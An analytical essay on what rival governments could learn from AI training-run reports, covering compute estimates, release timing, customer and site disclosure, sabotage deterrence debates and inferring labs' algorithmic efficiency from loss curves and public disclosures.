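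Finally, much of a lab's computing goes into experiments. OpenAI's final training runs took less than half of its research computing in 2024, and Epoch AI found the same at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they prepared to sell shares. Research and development took most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, and serving customers took less than a third, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Some of the specimen's 43.2 million chip-hours may have gone to experiments that shared the cluster, which would make the run smaller than it looks. Other experiments took place elsewhere, and the report doesn't cover them. So the chip-hours are better for estimating the most the run could have used than for estimating how much research the lab is doing.

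Reports may also be incomplete, and a rival would have to allow for that in every estimate.

### How fast runs are growing

A rival without reports would probably start from the historical trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90 per cent range of four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. The growth comes from more chips, faster chips and longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that the length of runs has grown about 1.4 times a year, so more and faster chips account for the remaining factor of about 3.6. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. After that, nearly all the growth would come from the number and type of chips, which a report would give.

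The trend can badly mislead a rival about a particular lab, because Epoch's trend follows the models that use the most computing. Starting from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP, a year of growth at the usual rate would take the largest run to 2.5×10^27 FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a twenty-fifth of that, including some that advanced the frontier. A rival that assumed every leading lab kept up with the trend would have overestimated those runs by more than 25 times.

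Spending figures would not have corrected the mistaken forecast. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that spending on computing grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A company can spend four times as much while its individual runs stay modest, because the money also pays for experiments and for serving users. McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent gain in capability. The FLOP figure would have been most useful as intelligence here, because it contradicted a reasonable forecast.

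### Forecasting a release

Recent large runs usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, so a rival that knows only when a run began can guess the end to within about 60 days. A rival that knows the end date only has to estimate how long the lab will spend on further training, testing and product preparation before release.

Labs rarely publish the dates of their runs, so measurements of this wait are scarce. The best recent evidence is a chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published in December 2026. It plots pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for Anthropic's models over time. Within hours, the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that three points at the end of the curve were internal models from August, September and November,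 none of which Anthropic had released.

The August model had therefore gone unreleased for at least 96 days by 5 December. This is a minimum for one model at one company, and Anthropic may never release the model. Some of that time may have gone into reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not capture, as Kaplan explains. Still, the chart gives a rival a starting point, and the case shows how quickly foreign readers search such a disclosure for details that were not its main subject.

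Suppose the specimen run starts on 1 January and ends on 31 March. If labs typically release a model three to six months after training ends, the rival can expect this one between the start of July and the end of September. If the rival also has reports on three earlier runs by the same lab, it can compare them with the public release dates to see how long the lab took to release each model. If the lab took 95, 105 and 115 days, the rival can narrow its forecast to between 4 and 24 July. It could use that forecast to bring forward a launch of its own or to prepare its cyber defences.

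The forecast would fail if the lab no longer trained each model from scratch. Based on the loss charts of Anthropic and OpenAI, Vladimir_Nesov thinks both companies probably continue pretraining older models. One run could then lead to several releases, and its end date would not indicate when any particular one would come. The release date may be the wrong date for a military planner to forecast anyway, since the lab can start using the model internally long before customers see it.

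### What a series of reports shows

Regular reports would let a rival learn a lab's habits. If a lab starts a large run every January and July, a missing report in July suggests a delay or a change of plan. If a run planned for 90 days stops after 30, and another starts two weeks later for the same customer on the same chips, the first attempt probably failed. The rival could not tell why, but it could push its forecast of the finish date back by about six weeks.

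A series of reports also makes each omission less effective. A lab's utilisation probably changes fairly slowly between runs on the same type of chip. If a single FLOP figure leaked, the rival could work out the utilisation for that run and apply it to the chip-hours in other reports to estimate their FLOP. A censor who removed FLOP figures from every report would also have to keep them from being disclosed elsewhere, including in the company's own publications.

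For a government, the most sensitive pattern may be how quickly the country can assemble chips for one task. Daley says a monitor could learn this and where the bottlenecks are, and warns that outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. Satellites already track construction, the slow part of the process. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, as Epoch AI reported in June.

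Redirecting chips that are already installed could be much faster, and satellites would show little change. If the specimen's lab ended its run and six weeks later started another on 200,000 chips, the rival would learn that the country could increase a single effort tenfold in six weeks. The rival would have to allow for that when estimating how much warning it would get of a crash programme.

### Notice before, during and after

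Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to a run, before training starts. A report at that stage describes a planned run, so the lab knows how many chips it has reserved and for how long, but has to estimate utilisation. If the specimen's lab then waited as long as Anthropic did with its August model, the rival would have at least six months' notice of the release.

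A run's date reveals less without its size. In its recent public commitments on slowing AI development, Anthropic put off a pretraining run until January 2027. Vladimir_Nesov mentions the delay in backslashN's thread and now guesses that the run will take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. Vladimir_Nesov previously expected 6×10^27 for the first big model of 2027, though that figure was for 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic. A full advance report would have given the lab's own plan, so no one reading it would have had to guess.

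Reports made during training would reveal more about problems as they happened. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log the chip-hours and time window of every job and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks. The public would see only how each company had divided its computing. In one of their examples, 64 per cent goes to research that makes models more capable, 19 per cent goes to serving customers, and 7 per cent is idle.

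If the specimen's lab had 100,000 chips in all, the run would use a fifth of them. If the lab took those chips from its products, the research share would jump within two weeks of the start. If it took them from other experiments, the published shares might not change. The idle share would also be hard to interpret. It covers breakdowns, spare machines and new equipment that has not started work, so a rise could mean trouble or expansion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of the company's own allocation in September, so Anthropic evidently thinks figures of this kind are safe enough to publish.

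Fortnightly reports on a single run would reveal much more. The specimen run would be expected to use 6.7 million chip-hours every two weeks. If one report showed only 3 million, the rival would know that the run was in trouble while the lab was still trying to fix it.

A report filed after training would be the most accurate, because the lab would know the actual chip-hours and utilisation. But the rival could use it only until the model's release, and if reports were due every quarter, most of that time could pass before the report was filed. An agreement might require both a plan before training and a result afterwards, so that inspectors could compare them. The rival could compare them too, and over several runs it would learn how often the lab finished on time and how reliable its plans were.

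## What the names of customers and sites give away

A rival could make most of the estimates above without knowing which lab the report was about. The customer and site fields link those estimates to a particular company and building. For the leading American labs this adds fairly little, because their partnerships with Microsoft and Amazon are public. The names reveal more about customers who prefer to keep their computing locations private, such as military agencies or Chinese labs renting chips abroad.

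A name can matter even when the amount of computing is tiny. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had signed a deal for 32 servers containing chips that Washington bans from China. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal covered 256 chips, about 1 per cent as many as in the specimen report. Nobody could learn much about Moonshot's research from that number, but the deal made news because it tied a particular lab to a banned chip.

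Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so a monitor could learn which sites support national-security work. Both governments would presumably want an exemption for military and intelligence customers. But if the provider files a report with the customer's name blacked out, the rival learns which building to watch. If the provider files no report, a rival that has estimated the site's capacity from satellite pictures may notice how little the site reports. Either government could also use the exemption to hide a forbidden run.

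### The American plan to identify foreign customers

The most detailed design for a customer field is an American proposal of January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), by the law firm DWT, summarises its two main requirements. American cloud companies would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and report on them to the Commerce Department. They would also have had to report any deal with a foreign customer that could result in a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* also covers foreign resellers and "special measures", meaning limits on service to particular people or countries, so the same rule would have let Washington identify a customer and then cut it off.

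Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips at the time, but they could legally rent them through the cloud. Washington would have learned which Chinese labs were training large models on American clouds, and Beijing would have received nothing in return. Heim and Egan (2023) openly described this advantage in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, advice they sent to the bureau a month earlier. They opposed a general ban on renting chips to China, partly because the United States could lose "access to intelligence". If a Chinese customer booked a record amount of computing, officials would see it and could still step in.

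Heim and Egan also wanted totals for each country every six months, including small jobs. A jump in small Chinese jobs could mean that a lab was splitting up a large run to avoid reporting it, or that Chinese companies were sending minor work abroad to free their own chips for training. So even a national total without names can give an ambiguous clue about training inside China.

Commerce took comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024. It was still a proposal in March 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. Its legal basis was two executive orders, the Biden order that Trump revoked and a January 2021 order from Trump's first term on identifying foreign cloud customers.

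The US government has since collected some of the same information through export controls. A licensing rule from January 2026, published in the Federal Register, requires applicants to list remote users who are, or whose parent company is, in China or six other named countries. Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

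The licence requirement for data centres has a low threshold. Morrison Foerster puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the arithmetic. A specimen chip scores 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, so a data centre reaches the threshold when it supplies Chinese companies with more than 750 such chips. The specimen run uses almost 27 times as many.

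Beijing protested against the November rule within a day. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and other countries, and threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead. In the statement, the spokesperson objected to losing access to the chips but did not mention what Washington would learn about Chinese customers.

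### Chinese training in other countries

There is a good deal of evidence that Chinese companies train models abroad, though much of it comes from unnamed insiders. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held data for training models on about 300 servers that their employer had rented there. The employer worked through a Malaysian company with local directors, so a customer field containing only the tenant's name would not have revealed the connection to China.

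By August 2026 the practice had a nickname, 外训内推, roughly "train abroad, run at home". People in the data-centre business told the magazine Caijing that many Chinese AI companies now did their heaviest training abroad and served users from data centres in China. The article, which the financial news site 华尔街见闻 carried as *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, adds that contracted data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor had grown from under 400 MW at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 GW. That figure includes customers from all countries, so it shows only that Johor had room for a lot of Chinese training.

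In the most specific accusation, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). "Likely" suggests that even the White House was inferring the purpose. Stan's *White House* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. A few months later, Chinese companies were hurrying to rent more Nvidia chips abroad before Washington tightened the rules, according to three people quoted in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

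If the specimen run took place in Johor for a Chinese lab, the compute provider would report it to the Malaysian government. All six fields would describe a Chinese company's work, and Beijing would have no say in who read them. A US-China agreement in which each government reported only on its own territory would not cover the run. The gap could be large, since chips abroad make up over a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing. If reporting instead depended on the customer's nationality, Beijing would have to collect records from foreign data centres it does not control.

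Washington has strong leverage over the host countries. The November rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Malaysia said it was already working with Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Bankers in Malaysia said about half the financing deals for new data centres had stalled. A government in that position would struggle to refuse an American request for customer records. So reports from Malaysia or Thailand could expose Beijing even if it never joined an exchange.

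The same pressure could eventually leave Washington knowing less. Data centres that already served Chinese companies on a large scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Those that don't get one may lose their Chinese tenants, and some of the training will probably move to China, where no foreign provider can report it. Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that a general ban would encourage China to develop its own capabilities and push customers towards less regulated countries.

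### Sanctions, suppliers and spies

A customer's name is most immediately useful for export control, because American law can treat two customers of the same data centre differently. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips depends on where the parent company is headquartered, even if the subsidiary operates elsewhere, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). Caijing lists two kinds of rental that were already illegal in August: renting by companies on American sanctions lists, and renting through a shell company to hide the real customer. An official needs the customer's name to detect the first kind and the name of the shell company's owner to detect the second.

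Filing a report that names a customer would also make it harder for a provider to claim later that it didn't know about the customer's ties. In May 2025 the bureau warned that supplying chips or cloud services to train models for Chinese companies might require a licence if the supplier knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. According to Kharon, a company that sells sanctions research, that knowledge could come from public information or from facts the customer supplied.

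The timing of the report determines what an official can do with the name. If the provider files before the specimen run starts, Washington could press the host country to stop it. If the provider files after the run ends, the model already exists, and Washington can only punish the companies involved.

A series of reports would also show how heavily a lab depends on one provider. Suppose a lab does four runs of the specimen's size in a year, three with the same provider. Anything that stops that provider could delay three-quarters of the lab's reported training. Moving elsewhere takes time. Heim and Egan noted that in 2023 even 512 chips usually required negotiations with a provider. A rival government could therefore put pressure on the provider, which may have sales or factories in the rival's country, instead of the lab. This works against American labs too. Public partnerships show that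 a lab uses a certain cloud company, but not how much of its training would stop without it.

An intelligence service could learn from the report which company and building to look at, and when a newly trained model, probably the most valuable file the lab owns, would be finished there. The people who maintain a lab's rented machines work for another company and attract less attention than the lab's researchers, who are often easy to identify from their publications. A service that had already penetrated the lab would gain little from this.

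The reports might also help recruiters. If they showed that a lab had not started a large run for a year, competitors could try to hire its researchers by offering them more computing. The gap would be weak evidence that the lab was short of computing, though, because it might be using its chips for experiments too small to report.

### Threats against AI projects

The worst use of a list of sites would be to plan sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put sabotage at the centre of their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that a state close to building it would threaten every other state, because it could use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it. Rivals would therefore try to stop the project, starting with espionage and cyberattacks and, if those failed, possibly by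 attacking data centres. Since each state knows this, none should risk an all-out bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation of the major powers.

Deterrence of this kind requires each side to know roughly where the other's projects are and how far they have got. Satellite images cannot show which of Epoch's 96 sites is training the model that matters, but a report filed in advance that named the site would. Someone who accepts the theory might welcome this, because a project at a known site is easier to threaten and its owner has more reason to be careful. The government whose lab is at that site would see the same report as helping a rival choose a target.

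Critics doubt that the threats would deter anyone. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), sorts the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into defence, threats of retaliation and positive inducements. A missile strike would be obvious, but a state could carry out a cyberattack or sabotage in secret, and the victim might not know whom to retaliate against. Sabotage might then become frequent, with neither side deterred. Mueller counts concealing facilities among the defences, and a report that names the site removes that defence. But he also counts transparency among the inducements that could make an attack less attractive.

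Another criticism is that states could misjudge each other's progress. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state that watches chips and data centres could miss an advance in algorithms. It might then attack a harmless project or fail to act against a real threat. Training-run reports would only partly fix this, because they cover computing but not methods. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, true or not. A report of an unusually large run could alarm a government even if the run was going badly.

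In the same collection, James Fearon disputes the premise that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance. He expects countries with nuclear weapons to remain able to destroy each other, because they can hide, move and diversify their weapons, and nobody could rehearse a perfect first strike. If he is right, a rival has less to gain from attacking a data centre, so publishing its location is less dangerous, though governments may not believe him.

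An attack would also have to come before the lab finishes training and copies the model elsewhere, because after that, damaging the original site would not remove the model. The site field is therefore most dangerous in a report that arrives before or during the run, which is also when an agreement meant to give warning would need it.

### Replacing names with codes

Replacing the customer's name with a code, such as "customer 7", and leaving the other fields alone would stop a casual reader, but a rival intelligence service could probably work out the name, because few organisations do the largest runs. Heim and Egan put the number of organisations training at the scale of 10^26 FLOP at fewer than a dozen in 2023. Epoch AI has already identified the unnamed customer in Nvidia's annual report as OpenAI.

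Suppose 12 labs could have commissioned the specimen run. The rival waits a few months and checks which of them have released a model that fits the run's size and dates. Suppose also that the right lab always fits, and that each of the 11 wrong ones has a one-in-four chance of fitting by coincidence. On average, 11 × ¼ = 2.75 wrong labs remain. If customer 7 appears in a second report, the rival can repeat the test, which leaves an average of 0.7 wrong labs. The table shows how quickly the code stops hiding the customer's identity in this and two other cases. All the numbers here and in the table are invented.

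| Possible customers | Wrong candidates at the start | After one report | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 companies, site unknown | 39 | 9.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 12 labs, site unknown | 11 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 tenants of a known site | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | less than 0.1 |

The first row may be the most realistic for a run of 20,000 chips today. Each of the five American labs in Epoch's estimates had at least 30 times that many chips at the end of 2025, and plenty of smaller companies could now afford a run of that size, so a code would protect them for a while. It would give much less protection for a run of 200,000 chips, which only a few labs could carry out, and runs of that size would matter most to an agreement.

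Naming the site does the most damage. If a site has only one large tenant, as Abilene apparently does, the rival needs no calculation. The November rule could make this worse for Chinese labs. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several data centres to consider separating the computing they supply to Chinese customers from the rest. If they put the Chinese customers in separate buildings, a building's address alone will reveal that its customers are Chinese.

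Hiding the site as well as the name would help, but a rival can still use the chip count to rule out buildings that are too small, and may notice a new building starting up on the date in the report. The provider could also use a new code for every report. In the 12-lab example, the rival would then be limited to the first column of results for any one run, with nearly four candidates to choose among. But a lab could also split a forbidden run into two smaller ones under different codes, and inspectors reading the reports would not know that both belonged to the same customer.

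## Inferring algorithmic progress from computing and capability

A rival that knows which lab did a training run can wait for the model to come out and then test it, as any customer can. The tests show what the lab achieved, and the report shows how much computing that took. By comparing the two, the rival can learn how efficient the lab's methods are, which it could not learn from satellite pictures or chip sales.

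Suppose the specimen's lab releases its model, and the rival finds that it scores the same as one of the rival's own models. If the rival's model took 6×10^26 FLOP to train and the lab's took 1.1×10^26, the lab's methods are about 5.5 times as efficient. Even if none of the rival's models has exactly the same score, the rival can estimate how much computing its methods would have needed to reach that score, because large labs know how their own models improve with more computing.

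### Effective compute

Researchers have measured efficiency in this way for years. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. The usual way to combine efficiency with the amount of computing is a quantity called effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains with a simple product:

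effective compute = computing used × efficiency of the methods relative to a reference date

If the rival takes its own current methods as the reference, their efficiency is 1 and its model has an effective compute of 6×10^26. The lab's model has about the same effective compute, 1.1×10^26 multiplied by an efficiency of 5.5. Algorithmic progress is growth in this efficiency. The name is slightly misleading, because the efficiency factor also includes better training data.

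Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares measuring it to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. Any computing the rival fails to count will therefore look like algorithmic progress.

The rival can convert the ratio into a lead in time if it knows how fast methods generally improve. If they improve sixfold a year, a 5.5-fold gap is a lead of 12 × log 5.5 ÷ log 6, or about 11 months. The rival can also use the ratio to interpret other evidence. If satellite pictures suggest that the lab has 100,000 chips, the rival should treat them as equivalent to about 550,000 chips running its own methods, provided the advantage holds for runs of other sizes.

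A report narrows this estimate considerably even if it omits the FLOP figure. With only its own guess of 0.5 to 3×10^26 FLOP for the specimen, the rival would get a ratio between 2 and 12 and a lead of 5 to 17 months. If the rival had the chip-hours and knew the lab trained in 8-bit, the ratio would be between 3.8 and 7.5 and the lead 9 to 13 months.

Small errors in testing matter too. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) relates the computing used to train 809 models to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. By their estimate, ten times more computing adds 0.79 to the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Raising a score from 80 to 82 per cent would then take about 1.5 times as much computing, and raising it from 90 to 92 per cent about twice as much. A rival that misjudges a strong model's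 score by two points could therefore be wrong about the lab's efficiency by a factor of two.

### How fast methods improve

Converting the ratio into months adds a much bigger uncertainty, because estimates of the rate of progress differ. The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, as reported in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). An influential 2024 study of 231 language models found slower progress. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it estimated that the computing needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or very roughly 3.5-fold a year.

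Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress, including later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times. The article adds that this guess might change from day to day for trivial reasons.

| Estimate | Fall in computing needed per year | Lead implied by a 5.5-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 29 months |
| 2024 study | 2.7-fold | 21 months |
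| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 16 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 11 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 9 months |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50-fold | 5 months |

Even if a rival knew the ratio exactly, its estimate of the lead could still range from five months to well over two years. For many decisions, the ratio itself would be more useful, because it shows how many more chips the rival would need to keep up using its present methods.

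The estimates disagree mostly because researchers lack data. To measure the trend, they need each model's release date, a measure of its capability and the amount of computing used to train it, which labs often keep secret. Researchers have made up for the missing data with strong assumptions. One of the earlier papers assumed that all labs were equally efficient at any given time. Epoch AI's writer, who worked on that paper, now calls the assumption clearly false. Parker Whitfill, a critic of the paper, argued that the real growth rate could be as much as nine times lower.

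Training-run reports would supply the missing computing figures. A rival government that received reports on every large run for two years could match them with public test scores and estimate each lab's rate of algorithmic progress. The reports would therefore reveal more together than separately, and the rival could use its estimates to reinterpret the first reports.

A single report is limited evidence about a lab's methods, because models from the same lab vary widely in how efficiently they use computing. After allowing for developer and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used its computing 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If that variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the efficiency of two models picked at random from one lab would differ by a factor of more than 5.5 about 40 per cent of the time. Some of the variation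 is probably noise from relying on one test. Even so, the rival should want several reports before it concludes that the lab has better methods rather than one good run.

### What Anthropic revealed in December

Anthropic disclosed some of what a training-run report would contain in Kaplan's article of 4 December 2026. Most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

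Kaplan attributed this to better algorithms and predicted, according to 机器之心, that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its research. Computing would still be perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it.

Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their figures. IT之家 reported that McCandlish also admitted that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue had become too important to keep the information secret.

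A rival could use the disclosure and public figures to estimate a minimum gain in efficiency. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP to train. A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 on less than 10^26 FLOP must have been more than five times as efficient, and probably much more, since it was also more capable. But at the ordinary rate of sixfold a year, efficiency improves fivefold in about 11 months. Staying below 10^26 FLOP would therefore be unsurprising for a model released in June 2026, and would not by itself show that Anthropic was ahead of its American competitors. To estimate the lead, the rival would need to know which models fell below the limit and by how much.

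Anthropic did not say, and its word "most" means the strongest models could have used far more. *Over eight months of progress in two* had guessed about 10^27 FLOP for Mythos, one of the company's most capable models, and the disclosure does not rule that out. Vladimir_Nesov, the LessWrong commenter who cut an earlier estimate after the announcement, thinks Mythos and the Fable models may well have exceeded the limit. Full reports under a 10^25 threshold would probably give the rival an exact number for most models of this kind.

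The claim that algorithms dominate recent progress appears to conflict with the statistical evidence. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to the amount of computing, and found that the computing used for the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold. But their data end in March 2025, before any of the models Kaplan was describing. They and Kaplan could both be right if growth in computing drove the frontier until then and better methods took over later. A rival relying on the older pattern would have drawn the wrong conclusion from Anthropic's small runs.

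### Two loss curves

Kaplan's article included a chart of pretraining loss, a kind of figure that labs had long treated as secret. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate the loss. The tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions.

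OpenAI had published its curve first. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that labs use loss to agree on limits to how fast they advance. He acknowledged that the numbers give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

The curve covers 13 models, all tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically assigned the right token a probability of 37 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, or 47 per cent, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732.

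Most of that improvement was recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The size of the change is somewhat uncertain because the set of test code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is.

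Anthropic's curve also became steeper. 机器之心 read the losses off the chart as 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet two years later, and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fable 5.2, the best released model, reached 0.237. The unreleased models from August, September and November reached 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225.

Those last three points are the part of the chart most valuable to a rival. In August, before it released Fable 5.2, Anthropic had a model that predicted text about as well, so outsiders who test only released models will tend to underestimate its pretraining. The newest internal model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch capability index, almost seven points above Fable 5.2.

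A rival cannot use the two charts to rank the companies by loss. In Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan points out that each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the curves' shapes are comparable. The curves also leave out everything the models learn after pretraining. The scores of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's index show how much models can learn at that stage.

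| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well, but reinforcement learning made o3 far more capable. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than both but scored well below o3.

Both companies also plotted loss against time, without showing the computing used for each point. Raschka would have liked to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, and a series of training-run reports would let a rival draw that chart. Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and Fable 5.2 a loss of 0.237. If Fable 5.2 took no more computing than Fable 5, Anthropic must have found better methods, but if it took several times as much, scale alone could explain the difference. Vladimir_Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is a continuation of Fable 5 with extra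 training. A report showing the extra chip-hours would largely settle whether that is right.

A rival learns more from a report that includes the loss curve than from one that has only test scores, because loss measures pretraining separately from the rest of the lab's work. But if a limit were based on loss, labs would have a reason to manipulate their loss. Kaplan warns that a lab can make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how it finishes pretraining, since customers don't pay for low loss itself.

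### What METR had to leave out

A month before the loss curve came out, Anthropic had made some effort to keep related evidence private. Staff of the evaluator METR spent eleven weeks at the company studying how much AI was speeding up its research. They did about fifteen interviews and examined internal benchmarks, headcount and training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

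METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up from test scores, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8, but the estimate fell to 1.4 when it used models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Readers have to take part of this on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. In return, METR could disclose any removals and say whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing parts included an analysis of what might slow the research down.

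The redactions are good evidence that a leading lab thinks details of its progress would help competitors, but those details went well beyond what a training-run report would contain. METR had seen figures on computing for each stage of training, forecasts for a future model and the company's own analysis of how much AI was helping. A rival with only the report's chip-hours, dates and customer would have to guess at nearly all of that.

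The information that remained public could still be useful to a rival. If the efficiency of Anthropic's methods were growing twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, a sixfold annual gain would become 36-fold, and the specimen's 5.5-fold advantage would represent less than six months' work. The rival could not assume this faster growth from METR's measurements, because they track capability, which also depends on the amount of computing. Anthropic's reports would let the rival separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more computing.

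Companies' views on what is too sensitive can change quickly. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had no inside information but strongly suspected that the unredacted METR report contained Anthropic's loss figures. If he was right, Anthropic removed those figures in November and published them in December, OpenAI having published its own in the meantime.

### DeepSeek-V3

The best Chinese example is DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model, in which the lab volunteered almost everything a training-run report would contain. The report gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, about a fifteenth of the specimen run. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had given slower connections to comply with American export rules. Pretraining took 2.664 million of the hours, or 54 days on that cluster.

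The report also describes the model's design, so a reader can calculate the FLOP without knowing the utilisation. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, took nearly 12 times as much. Yet Epoch AI gives V3 the higher capability score, 136.5 against Llama's 127.7, and their error ranges do not overlap. Methods improving sixfold a year would have improved only about twofold in those five months. An American analyst could reasonably conclude that DeepSeek was several times more efficient than Meta, though the score is for a March 2025 update of V3, which had more training after the original release.

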